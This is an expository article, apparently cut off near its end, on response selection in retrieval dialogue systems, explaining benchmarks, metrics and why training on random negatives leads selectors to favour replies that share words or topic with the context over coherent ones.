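# Keyword and topic shortcuts in dialogue response selection

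## How a model chooses a reply

Response selection is the task of choosing, from a list of ready-made replies, the one that best continues a conversation. It is part of research on dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people in ordinary language. Its best-known product is the chatbot that answers with prewritten sentences. Many models trained for the task came to favour replies that repeat the conversation's words or stay on its topic, even when those replies make no sense as the next turn.

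A response selector is a model that scores each candidate reply against the context, which is the conversation so far, and picks the candidate with the highest score. It picks one even if every candidate is bad. *A Survey on Response Selection for Retrieval-based Dialogues* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) represents the context as a sequence C = {u₁, …, uₙ} of n turns and the candidates as r₁ to rₘ, and the selector computes a matching score s(C, r) for each candidate. Early work used only the last message (n = 1), while later work mostly scores candidates against several turns.

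### Uses

A retrieval chatbot picks its replies from an index of past human conversation. *Multi-hop Selector Network for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots* (Yuan, Lv and colleagues, 2019) names two commercial examples, Microsoft's XiaoIce and Alibaba's shopping assistant AliMe Assist. *Sequential Matching Network* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes how the program adds the five most distinctive words from the earlier turns to the user's last message and sends the result to a search engine, which returns a short list of candidates. The selector then ranks the candidates, and the user receives the top one. In a test on 1,000 contexts, the search returned an acceptable reply for only 667.

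Han, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model* that some systems skip the search and score every utterance in the database. They also say that a working chatbot encounters on-topic negatives almost every time it answers. An on-topic negative, which many papers call an "adversarial negative", is a wrong candidate that shares words or topic with the context. A search by words or by meaning will turn up plenty of them.

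Selectors also re-rank replies that other programs have produced. In *Weakly-Supervised Neural Response Selection from an Ensemble of Task-Specialised Dialogue Agents* (2020), several dialogue agents each propose a reply and a selector picks one. Tao and colleagues describe a model that re-orders candidate replies according to whether they contradict something said earlier.

The remaining use is automatic scoring. In *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers had no good, cheap way to grade a system that writes its own replies. Human judges cost too much, and BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts word sequences shared with a reference text, gives a very low score to a sensible reply worded differently from the recorded one. They proposed selection performance as a useful measure for the time being, hypothesizing that progress at selecting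 replies would eventually lead to progress at writing them. A trained selector can also grade replies directly, because it needs only a context and a reply from any source to produce a score.

### How researchers build a benchmark

The Ubuntu corpus of Lowe and colleagues was built using the standard method. The researchers extracted about 930,000 two-person conversations, averaging 7.71 turns each, from the 2004 to 2015 chat logs of channels where volunteers help users of the Ubuntu operating system. To make a test item, they cut a conversation at some point. Everything before the cut is the context, and the turn that actually came next is the positive, or correct reply. For the wrong reply, called a random negative, they took a turn at random from elsewhere in the test set.

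One item comes from a conversation about moving disk drives. The positive reply is the user's decision to buy an enclosure and copy the files over USB. The negative reply, taken from another conversation, is advice on how to list and stop running programs.

In training, every turn from the third onward serves once as a positive example, so a ten-turn conversation yields eight positives, and each is paired with one random negative. The test is harder, with nine negatives for each positive. The copy that later papers share has a million context–reply pairs for training and half a million for testing, or 50,000 test contexts with ten candidates each.

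Training on such pairs usually treats each one alone. If g is the selector's score for a pair, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a true next turn and 0 for a negative, the selector of Wu and colleagues learns by reducing the sum over all pairs of

−[y log g + (1 − y) log(1 − g)].

During training, the penalty is small when the model scores true next turns near 1 and negatives near 0. The model compares ten candidates for the same context only at test time.

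The recipe is attractive because nobody has to label anything. But a reply counts as "wrong" only because it did not come next in this conversation, and Tao and colleagues warn that many negatives are mislabelled, meaning they are acceptable replies. A random negative also tends to concern another subject, so a selector can often reject it on topic alone. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) still uses the recipe, building its Ubuntu test from the true next turn and one, two or five random ones.

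Two Chinese corpora usually appear beside Ubuntu in results tables, but neither uses random negatives throughout. The Douban corpus, which Wu and colleagues took from discussion groups on a social network, has random negatives in training. For its test set, they used a real chatbot's search procedure to retrieve ten candidates for each context from 15 million post–reply pairs on the microblogging site Weibo, and three people judged each candidate. *Modeling Multi-turn Conversation with Deep Utterance Aggregation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents the E-commerce corpus, which contains conversations between customers and staff on the shopping platform Taobao. Its negatives, in both training and testing, come from a keyword search on the last turn plus five key words from the context. Papers that describe all three corpora as "random negative" benchmarks are therefore correct only about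 Ubuntu and Douban's training set.

### Measures and chance levels

The usual measure is R10@1, the share of contexts for which the model ranks the right reply first among ten candidates. More generally, Rn@k is the share for which the right reply is in the top k of n candidates. Random ranking would score k/n, which is 10% for R10@1, 20% for R10@2 and 50% for R10@5.

Precision at 1 is the share of contexts for which the top-ranked candidate is a right reply. It equals R10@1 when each context has exactly one right reply. The two measures differ on Douban, where a context may have several. R10@1 is the fraction of a context's right replies that appear in first place, so a context with three right replies can score at most 0.33, which partly explains low R10@1 scores on Douban. A random pick still scores 10% on average, because it is three times as likely to be right but gets a third of the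 credit when it is. Precision at 1 can reach 1 however many right replies a context has, and its chance level rises with that number.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. When each test item has one right reply and one wrong reply, the decision is correct if the right reply scores higher, and random guessing is 50% accurate. With two wrong replies, guessing is 33% accurate, and with five, 17%. Accuracy is misleading if the model labels candidates one at a time and the mix of right and wrong replies is uneven. If nine in ten replies are wrong, a program that labels every reply "wrong" is 90% accurate.

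| Test | Right replies among the candidates | Measure | Blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, pairs | 1 in 2 | accuracy (R2@1) | 50% |
| Ubuntu, lists of ten | 1 in 10 | R10@1 | 10% |
| Douban | about 1.8 in 10 | precision at 1 | about 18% |
| Han and colleagues, hand-written wrong replies | 1 in 2 | precision at 1 | 50% |
| Han and colleagues, retrieved candidates | 4.4 in 10 | precision at 1 | 44% |

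The Douban row is based on an estimate of about 1.8 acceptable candidates per scored context. Wu and colleagues report 1.18 per context over the 10,000 pairs they had judged, but they scored models only on the 667 contexts that had at least one acceptable candidate. Dividing the acceptable candidates among those 667 contexts gives the higher average.

Without the chance level, a score can look much better or worse than it is. Lowe and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time, and it scored 87.8% on pairs and 60.4% on lists of ten. The second result is, if anything, more impressive, because chance is 50% for pairs and 10% for lists of ten. They also tested TF-IDF, a formula that compares two texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight. It isn't designed to recognize replies, but it still ranked the right one first in 41.0% of the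 Ubuntu lists, four times chance. Yuan and colleagues report that it scored 15.9% on E-commerce and 9.6% on Douban, the latter no better than a random pick. The corpora differ in language and subject, so the comparison is rough, but when candidates come from a keyword search, nearly all of them share words with the context, so shared words are a poor way to tell them apart.

### Overlap, topic and coherence

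Overlap means the words a candidate shares with the context. A common way to measure it is Jaccard similarity. Take the set A of different words in one text and the set B of different words in the other, and divide the number of words they have in common by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The index ranges from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when their vocabularies are identical. Word order and repetition do not affect it, as *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) points out in applying the index to a model's outputs.

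Suppose a traveller writes "My train leaves at nine" and a friend answers "Do you need a lift to the station?" The traveller could reply "Yes please, that would help" or "I can give you a lift to the station". The context contains 13 different words. The first reply has five words and shares none with the context, so its Jaccard similarity is 0/18 = 0. The second has nine words and shares six (you, a, lift, to, the, station), so its similarity is 6/(13 + 9 − 6) = 6/16, or 0.375. But the first reply is the good one. The second makes no sense, because the traveller who has to catch a train is offering to drive the friend who has the car.

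The figure depends on what one counts. The counter-offer's score rises to 6/11, about 0.55, when it is compared with the friend's question alone, and falls to 2/7, about 0.29, if small words such as "a", "to" and "you" are removed first. Han and colleagues, who worked in Korean, computed four scores for every reply, comparing it with the whole context and with the last turn, each time using two ways of dividing text into units. In the train example, the order is the same whichever count is used, because the acceptance always scores zero. Even a random negative like "Have you tried restarting the printer?" scores higher than the right answer, getting 2/17, about 0.12, from "you" and "the".

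Overlap is one part of content similarity, which is how close a candidate is to the context in words or meaning, whether or not it answers the context. If the counter-offer said "ride" instead of "lift", it would lose a shared word but be just as close in meaning. Models capture this by turning each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that related texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. In the 2020 work on choosing among several agents, the trained selector did better than a baseline that picked the reply with the highest cosine.

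A reply is coherent if it makes sense as the next turn, given who said what, when and why. The counter-offer is on topic but incoherent. The acceptance has hardly any topic and would suit almost any offer of help, but it is coherent here because the friend has just made one. If the friend had said "I can give you a lift to the station" one turn earlier, straight after "My train leaves at nine", it would have been a good reply, even though it shares no words with the context at that point.

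Real selectors make the same mistake in less obvious cases. Wu and colleagues report a Douban conversation in which one speaker refuses to buy a pair of running shoes because they are fake, and the other asks whether that is the only reason. Their model gave a high score to a reply in which the first speaker says the shoes are not fake and the worry is their date of manufacture. The reply matches the subject and even the form of the question, but contradicts what the same speaker has just said. In *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish a reply related to the dialogue from the utterance that comes next in it.

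### Shortcuts and out-of-distribution tests

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons by the shape's position in the image, and did no better than chance once position was no longer tied to shape.

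Test data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different source than the training data or were built by a different procedure. Douban's test set differs in both ways, because a search engine retrieved its candidates from another website, while the negatives in its training set are random turns from Douban.

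## Why random wrong replies teach topic matching

Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) observe in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* that models trained on random negatives learn to treat content similarity as a sign of coherence, because these negatives often have little in common with the dialogue context. Models learn this partly because of the training loss and partly because of the order in which neural networks pick up cues.

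### The score that minimizes the loss

Take a training set with as many random negatives as true next turns. Write p(r|c) for the probability that reply r comes next after context c, and p(r) for the frequency of r among all turns in the corpus. Among the true pairs, c and r occur together in proportion to p(c)p(r|c). Among the wrong pairs they occur together in proportion to p(c)p(r), because the researchers pick the wrong reply without regard to the context. The same pair can therefore turn up under both labels, and the share of its appearances that carry the label "right" is

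q = p(r|c) / [p(r|c) + p(r)].

For this pair the loss averages −[q log g + (1 − q) log(1 − g)], where g is the selector's output, and the average is smallest when g = q. The odds q/(1 − q) are simply p(r|c)/p(r), so the best possible score, written as log odds, is

s*(c, r) = log [p(r|c) / p(r)].

Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. It is zero if the reply is as common after this context as anywhere else, and positive if the context makes the reply more likely. The result also holds outside dialogue. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives it for both widely used losses that contrast true pairs with random ones, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) notes that word vectors trained against random words approximate the same log ratio.

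Some models train on whole lists instead of single pairs. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual list loss, InfoNCE, as the cross-entropy for picking out the one positive among several independent negatives. The best score is then log [p(r|c)/p(r)] plus a constant that may differ between contexts, according to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues, 2021). The constant doesn't change the ranking of candidates for one context, but scores from different contexts are not comparable. Using k random negatives per true reply instead of one in the pairwise loss also preserves the ranking, because it lowers every score by log k.

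### A topic term and a coherence term

Suppose that every reply has one topic t, which a reader could tell from the reply alone. Then p(r|c) = p(t|c) p(r|t,c) and p(r) = p(t) p(r|t), and the best score splits into two parts:

log [p(r|c)/p(r)] = log [p(t|c)/p(t)] + log [p(r|t,c)/p(r|t)].

The topic term, log [p(t|c)/p(t)], measures how much more common the reply's topic is after this context than in the corpus as a whole. The coherence term, log [p(r|t,c)/p(r|t)], measures how much more likely the reply is after this context than in general, among replies on the same topic. It also includes anything the context reveals beyond topic, such as a speaker's tone or favourite phrases, so "coherence" is a slightly loose name for it.

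Gupta and colleagues examined the output of reply-writing models, candidates returned by search systems and wrong replies written by people, and sorted the faults of on-topic replies into seven kinds. In one example, someone asks a job applicant what starting salary they would expect, and the reply is "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary," which is something the employer would say. In another, the reply to a question about plans for Monday describes what the speaker did yesterday. Both replies are close to the context in topic, so only the coherence term can count against them.

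Sordoni and colleagues use the same chain rule of probability as the equation above, but they split the context instead of the reply. One term covers what can be learned about the rest of the conversation from the most recent utterance, and the other covers what the earlier turns add.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented corpus to show how large the two terms can be. Its conversations cover 100 equally common topics, and the true next turn stays on the context's topic 90% of the time. An on-topic reply is 0.9/0.01 = 90 times as common after the context as in the corpus overall, so its topic term is log 90, or about 4.5 (all logarithms here are natural). A reply on any one of the other 99 topics is about a tenth as common after the context as in the corpus overall, so its topic term is about −2.3.

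Suppose a selector detects only topic. On balanced pairs, it accepts the 90% of true replies that are on topic and rejects the 99% of random negatives that are off topic, so its accuracy is 94.5%. On lists with nine random negatives, its R10@1 is about 87% if it breaks ties at random. Of the 13 points it loses, about nine come from true replies that change the subject and four from random negatives that happen to be on topic. If all ten candidates are on topic, it scores them all the same, and R10@1 falls to chance, which is 10%.

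Suppose that some replies show a recognizable sign of coherence, such as answering the question just asked, and that three in four true on-topic replies show this sign but only one in four random replies from the same topic do. Replies with the sign are then three times as common after this context as among random replies from the topic, and replies without it are one-third as common.

Even the ideal classifier gives the incoherent reply a high score. The odds that this reply is the true next turn are 90/3 = 30 to 1, so its probability is 30/31, or about 0.97. The coherent reply gets 270/271, or about 0.996. An on-topic reply scores below 0.5 only if it is more than 90 times rarer than the average reply on the topic. These probabilities are correct for the training set, where almost every on-topic reply is the true next turn.

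The ideal selector still ranks the coherent reply above the incoherent one. When every candidate is on the same topic, the topic term is the same for all of them and the coherence term alone decides the order. A selector that cannot tell such candidates apart has therefore failed to learn something that would have lowered its loss. The amount is tiny, however:

| In the invented corpus | Topic only | Topic and sign of coherence |
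|---|---|---|
| Average loss per pair (guessing: 0.693) | 0.195 | 0.192 |
| Accuracy, balanced pairs | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| R10@1, nine random negatives | 87% | 89% |
| R10@1, all ten candidates on topic | 10% | 28% |

Learning the topic cuts the average loss by about 0.5. Learning the sign of coherence cuts it by a further 0.0027, less than 1/180 as much, and does not change accuracy on pairs, because no on-topic reply drops below the cut-off of 0.5. If the selector can also recognize the sign in replies that change the subject, the further reduction is 0.027, about an eighteenth of the reduction from topic. If every reply in training, right or wrong, were on topic, learning the sign would cut the loss by 0.13 per pair, which is the main argument for changing the negatives.

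In one kind of case, the loss itself favours the wrong reply. In the conversation about the lift to the station, suppose "Yes please, that would help" is ten times as common after an offer of help as in conversation at large. Its odds are then 10 to 1, and the ideal classifier gives it a probability of 0.91. If the traveller's counter-offer is three times rarer than the average on-topic reply, it gets 0.97, as before, and ranks first. The acceptance would rank first only if the counter-offer were more than nine times rarer than the average. The ideal score is the best possible guide when the wrong candidates are random turns, but not necessarily when a search engine has picked them for their topic. A plain right answer with no topic words is then most at risk of being ranked below a wrong candidate.

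### Why the easy cue comes first

The pairwise loss changes a selector's score for a pair in proportion to g − y, the gap between its output and the label. Once the selector in the invented corpus has learned to match topics, it gives on-topic true replies a probability of 0.989, so the gap for each is only 0.011. The gap is nearly 1 for on-topic random negatives, the pairs from which it could learn that a reply can be on topic and still wrong. But these are one in 200 of all pairs and account for about 12% of the remaining loss. About 60% comes from true replies that change the subject, and a model can reduce that part of the loss without learning to tell two on-topic replies apart.

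Training on lists has a related limit. Sordoni and colleagues explain that a list of K candidates can capture at most log K nats of the information shared by a context and its reply (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit for ten candidates is 2.3 nats, but in the invented corpus topic alone carries 3.8 nats. A list would need at least 46 candidates to capture all the topic information.

A real network might still learn coherence, since doing so brings a small gain. But neural networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to settle on the simplest rule that predicts the labels. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on synthetic datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, but one was much simpler than the rest. The trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling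 all the complex features made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained on the same amount of data without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to use the complex ones. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proved a version of this for small networks on data that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate.

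Topic does not predict the labels perfectly, so a selector may still learn other cues. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes experiments in which the simple features worked only for certain subgroups of the data, and the networks did not entirely ignore the complex features. The paper compares this result to a decision tree with several levels, whereas the extreme bias found in earlier work resembles a tree with one level. If the same holds for response selection, a selector would rely on topic wherever topic seems sufficient and use other cues only in the remaining cases. It could then learn something about coherence but fail to use it on a wrong reply that is on topic.

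Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) provide the closest evidence from language in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*. They trained BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of plain text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Single words partly predict the labels in this dataset, as "not" does for contradiction. The researchers scored each training example by how strongly it encouraged such shortcuts, then trained the model on the higher-scoring half before the harder half. Accuracy on held-out examples rose during the first half and fell back during the second. They conclude that in ordinary training, where the examples are mixed, the model learns the shortcuts first and the loss drops quickly as it does so.

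Their scoring method makes this weaker evidence about timing, because part of an example's score was the similarity between the words the model relied on after one pass through the data and those it relied on at the end. Examples where these words changed little therefore scored high by construction. Du and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a separate experiment, where they put a rare quotation mark in front of a tenth of the training examples labelled "follows" and trained a smaller relative of BERT on the result. The model then answered "follows" for every test item that had the mark, whether or not that was correct, while scoring 82% on ordinary items. It had learned other cues but did not use them when the mark was present.

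Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will move on to a harder cue. They treat learning as compression. The total cost of a rule is

(bits needed to describe the rule) + N × (average bits needed to correct its predictions),

where N is the number of training examples, and the learner takes the rule with the lowest total. A complex rule wins only once N is large enough for its savings on each example to repay its longer description. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of the description from how much extra loss a network runs up before it has learned the rule, so a simple rule is, in effect, one that a network learns from few examples.

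They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and the colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. Across their set-ups, which also included a complex but unreliable clue, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switch was gradual, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt one. The theory also so far covers only rules that use separate sets of features, so it fits response selectors less closely, since they can combine topic with coherence.

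The theory still helps in interpreting the invented example. Over a million training pairs, the size of the Ubuntu set, topic would save about 720,000 bits and the sign of coherence about 3,900. A network would learn the sign only if adding it to the topic rule took fewer than 3,900 bits. A network trained from scratch may well need more than that to recognize whether a turn answers a question and comes from the right speaker at the right time. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed, because a pretrained network's weights already contain much of the necessary structure. That would favour selectors built on BERT over the older ones, although Du and colleagues found many shortcuts in BERT too.

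### Next-sentence prediction and sentence order

BERT's pretraining included a task, next-sentence prediction, that uses random negatives in almost the same way. The model is given two stretches of text and predicts whether they were consecutive in the original. Half of the pairs are consecutive, and the other half join stretches from different documents. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *ALBERT* that these wrong pairs differ from right ones in both topic and coherence. They suspected that models solve the task by topic, which is easier to learn. BERT's main task, filling in hidden words, already teaches the model much about topic.

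Their alternative, sentence-order prediction, uses the same right pairs but makes each wrong pair by swapping the two consecutive stretches of text. Both orders contain the same words, so a model can't use topic or word overlap to tell which is right. Lan and colleagues then trained three copies of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on Wikipedia and a collection of books. All three learned to fill in hidden words. One had no other task, one also had next-sentence prediction, and one also had sentence-order prediction. Guessing scores 50% on either sentence-pair task.

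| Extra task in training | Accuracy on next-sentence prediction | Accuracy on sentence order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% |

The model trained to spot unrelated text became good at that but learned nothing measurable about order. It scored 52.0% on the order task, no better than the model trained on neither task. Lan and colleagues conclude that next-sentence prediction teaches only topic shift. The model trained on order was never trained to reject text from another document, but it was 78.9% accurate on that task, presumably because unrelated text is also incoherent. The model trained specifically for that task scored 90.5%, so training on order does not make training on topic redundant. On a set of standard language tests, the order-trained model averaged 80.1, compared with 79.2 for next-sentence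 prediction and 79.0 for no extra task.

Later work often repeats this diagnosis. Chen (2022), one of ALBERT's creators, repeats it in *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*. In *Improving Long Document Topic Segmentation Models With Enhanced Coherence Modeling*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2023) also describe next-sentence prediction as a fusion of topic and coherence. They contrast it with the training of StructBERT, which has to distinguish right order, reversed order and text from another document. Both works restate the diagnosis, and the experimental support for it still comes from Lan and colleagues' table.

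That evidence is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the usual summary suggests. The models were given written prose, where order is only one part of coherence, and evidence on replies has to come from tests with on-topic negatives. The measure is also coarse. If Lan and colleagues had each pair labelled separately, as the task's yes-or-no form suggests, even an ideal next-sentence model might have scored close to 50% on order. Two passages from the same article are so much more likely to be consecutive than two random passages that such a model could label both orders consecutive, just as the ideal classifier in the invented corpus gives 0.97 to an incoherent reply. The 52.0% therefore doesn't show whether the model gave the correct order a slightly higher score. Comparing its scores for the two orders of each pair would show this.

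## How models turn shared words into a high score

Training on random negatives rewards a selector for matching topics, but how shared words affect the final score depends on the selector's design. Tao and colleagues classify the designs by when the context and the candidate interact. Matching networks compare them word by word from the start. Bi-encoders turn each text into a single vector and compare only the vectors. Cross-encoders join the two texts and process them as one. In each design, shared words can produce an easily detected signal. Training sets the weight on that signal, as none of the designs has a built-in rule that a shared word must count in a candidate's favour.

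### Matching networks

In the Sequential Matching Network (SMN) of Wu and colleagues, every word starts as a vector of 200 numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. For each turn u and candidate r, SMN fills in a grid with a row for every word in the turn and a column for every word in the candidate. Each cell holds a dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers:

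M₁(i, j) = e(uᵢ) · e(rⱼ).

Here e(uᵢ) is the vector for the turn's i-th word and e(rⱼ) is the vector for the candidate's j-th word. For vectors of a given length, the dot product is largest when they point the same way, as the vectors for two copies of the same word do. Cells that compare a word with itself therefore tend to hold large values, and cells that compare related words hold fairly large ones.

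In the conversation about the lift to the station, the friend's question has eight words and the traveller's incoherent counter-offer has nine, so their grid has 72 cells. In six of these cells, the two words are the same. Five of the six form a diagonal line because both texts contain the phrase "a lift to the station". The good reply, "Yes please, that would help", has a grid of 40 cells, none of which contains a match.

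SMN also fills in a second grid, which compares stretches of text. A GRU, a network that processes words in order and updates a running summary after each one, converts both texts into sequences of summaries. Each cell uses a learned matrix to compare a summary from one text with a summary from the other, so its value depends on word order. The matrix can also give high values to pairs that belong together without being alike, such as an offer and "yes please".

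Filters then slide over both grids, each covering a three-by-three block of cells at a time. A filter can respond to a pattern such as a diagonal line of matches. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block of the filter's output, so one strong match survives while the mismatches around it disappear. Max-pooling also loses some information about position, because the pooled value is the same wherever in the block the match occurred.

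SMN reduces each turn to a vector of 50 numbers describing how it matched the candidate. A second GRU combines these vectors from the oldest turn to the latest, and its final state gives the score. The order of the turns can so affect the result, but nothing in the input identifies the speaker. SMN would have to infer from the alternation of turns that the person offering the lift is the one who needs it.

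Wu and colleagues removed parts of SMN to see how much each contributed. On Ubuntu, R10@1 was 70.4% with the word grid alone, 71.5% with the second grid alone, and 72.3% with both. Comparing single words was therefore enough to get close to the full score, at least against random negatives.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network*, kept the grids but replaced the GRUs with attention, an operation that updates each word's vector with a weighted mix of other words' vectors. Their model, DAM, stacks five layers of attention and compares each turn with the candidate at six levels, the original word vectors and the output of each layer. It makes each comparison in two ways, so each pair of words gets 12 numbers. Filters and max-pooling then run over all the turns together. The attention formula has no term for word position,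 so word order can affect the score only through the layout of the grid.

Zhou and colleagues intended DAM to use shared words. They say a selector should find both overlapping words, such as "packages" and "package", and hidden links, such as an "it" that refers to a program named earlier. In the one Ubuntu conversation they plotted, nouns and verbs dominated the matches at the lowest level, while pairs such as "do" and "what" became more important at the highest. They also examined 100 of DAM's worst errors, and logical contradiction was one of the two main kinds. In their example, a speaker wants to stay at home tomorrow, a friend suggests a hike, and the wrong candidate is "Sure, I was planning to go out tomorrow." This reply fits the friend's suggestion but contradicts the speaker's earlier statement.

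### Coupons in answer to a question about clips

Yuan and colleagues give an example from the E-commerce corpus in which both SMN and DAM choose wrongly. A customer who is buying nuts asks for a lower price, and the seller mentions coupons on the homepage. The customer then asks for some nut clips, the seller agrees, and the customer asks how many. These are the scores for the two candidates:

| Candidate | SMN | DAM |
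|---|---|---|
| "One clip for every package." (right) | 0.832 | 0.854 |
| "OK, we will give you a coupons worth $1." (wrong) | 0.925 | 0.947 |

In the English translation, the coupon reply shares five different words with the nine turns of context: "we", "will", "give", "you" and "coupons". Several of them occur in more than one turn, so the word grids contain 11 cells where a word meets itself. The right reply has only two, and only if "clip" counts as a match for "clips". (It probably would in the Chinese original, where nouns have no such plural ending.)

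Yuan and colleagues conclude that the coupon reply scores highest because its overlap with each turn adds up, even for old turns that no longer matter. Their model, the Multi-hop Selector Network (MSN), therefore filters the context before matching. It scores each turn for similarity to the last turn, and to averages of the last few turns in case the last one is only "ok". Turns that score below a threshold are dropped or count for less. On E-commerce, this filter raised R10@1 from 55.4% to 60.6%.

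The filter would solve only part of the problem in this example. Removing everything before the request for clips would get rid of the match on "coupons", but eight of the 11 matching cells are in the last three turns. Those eight involve only common words such as "will" and "you", so a trained model may give them little weight.

Yuan and colleagues picked this single example to illustrate the fault, and the two replies differ in more than overlap. The coupon reply is also longer, and it would have been a sensible answer to the earlier request for a lower price. Isolating the effect of overlap would require rewording the reply and scoring it again. But errors of some kind were common, since SMN ranked the right reply first in only 45.3% of E-commerce contexts. SMN and DAM probably trained on this corpus. If so, their training data already included many on-topic negatives from its keyword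 search, and random negatives cannot fully explain this mistake.

### Words added to every candidate

Yuan and colleagues followed the example with a larger test. They drew one, two or three words at random from the context and appended them to every candidate in the Ubuntu test set, without retraining the models. Besides SMN, DAM and MSN, they tested two other matching networks, DUA and MRFN. The scores are R10@1:

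| Model | Original candidates | One word added | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMN | 72.6% | 66.2% | 63.8% | 57.1% |
| DUA | 75.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 52.7% |
| DAM | 76.7% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| MRFN | 78.6% | 65.4% | 65.1% | 58.2% |
| MSN | 80.0% | 70.7% | 66.2% | 64.6% |

All five models scored much lower, although even the lowest score was five times chance. A person would probably ignore a stray word or two at the end of each reply.

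The test shows that added words affect the models' scores, but it does not directly show a preference for overlap, because the right reply received extra words too. If each shared word raised a score by the same amount, adding one to all ten candidates would leave their order unchanged. Max-pooling may explain why the order changed. A new match adds little to a block that already contains a strong one but a lot to a block that has none, so a random negative could gain more than the right reply. Alternatively, the models may have handled the replies badly because they had never seen text with loose words at the end. Adding words from unrelated conversations, or changing only the wrong candidates, would help separate these explanations.

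The size of the fall is also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues copied the other models' original scores from earlier papers but ran the published code themselves for the altered candidates, so the fall would include any difference between the two set-ups. This might be why MRFN lost 13.2 points with the first word and only 0.3 with the second.

With three added words, MSN lost 15.4 points, SMN lost 15.5 and DAM lost 22.4. MSN filters the context, which Yuan and colleagues say makes a model more robust, but SMN has no filter and held up almost as well.

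### Bi-encoders

A bi-encoder has no grid. In the version that Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) describe in *Poly-encoders*, one BERT-sized network converts the context into a vector of 768 numbers, and a second network does the same for the candidate. The score is the dot product of the two:

s(C, r) = y(C) · y(r).

Each network produces its vector without access to the other text, so a chatbot can compute the vectors of all its stored replies in advance and compare a new context with millions of them.

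A shared word raises the score only if it moves both vectors in the same direction. Shared words probably do this at first, because the two networks start with identical weights and so give identical texts identical vectors. Training then updates the networks separately, so the vector for an offer can move closer to the vector for an acceptance even if the two texts share no words.

Each network receives the position of every word, but word order can get lost when the network compresses the whole context into one vector, before comparing it with any candidate. The topic helps distinguish the correct response from almost any set of random negatives, while knowing that the friend is the one with the car rarely does. Humeau and colleagues' input also doesn't label who is speaking.

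Humeau and colleagues trained the bi-encoder to pick the true reply to each context, using the true replies to other contexts in the same batch as wrong answers, or negatives. Raising the number of negatives from 31 to 511 increased accuracy from 81.0% to 83.3% on ConvAI2, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, where each context has 20 candidates. A larger batch may also provide a little training in coherence, since some of the negatives will share the context's topic. In the invented corpus with 100 topics, about five of 511 random negatives would do so.

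### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder receives the context and the candidate as one sequence. Each word's vector is the sum of three vectors that represent the word itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the context or the candidate. In every layer, attention connects each candidate word with each context word. A final step converts the first output vector into a score.

Two copies of a word have the same word embedding, so attention can easily link them in the first layer. The network also has the information to do more than match words, since it receives word order and can interpret each candidate word using the context. Whether it uses that information depends on what reduces the training loss.

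The usual labels distinguish the context from the candidate but not one speaker from another. Tao and colleagues draw a layout for selectors of this type in which a marker follows each turn, so the network can infer the speaker if two people alternate strictly. They also describe a 2020 model that adds a speaker vector to BERT's input.

Humeau and colleagues found that the cross-encoder scored higher than the bi-encoder on the ConvAI2 test set, at 84.8% against 81.7%. The wrong candidates in ConvAI2 are random, so the result does not show which design is better at rejecting a wrong candidate that is on topic. The cross-encoder is also too slow to search a large collection, because it must process the context again for every candidate. Their poly-encoder is a compromise that stores one vector for each candidate but represents the context with several, which it weights using the candidate's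 vector.

### Jumbled replies and lists of nouns

A scorer that relies mainly on which words a reply contains should still accept the reply when its words are scrambled. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, using correct replies from DailyDialog++, their collection of everyday English conversations. The models they tested scored each reply separately and accepted any that scored above 0.5.

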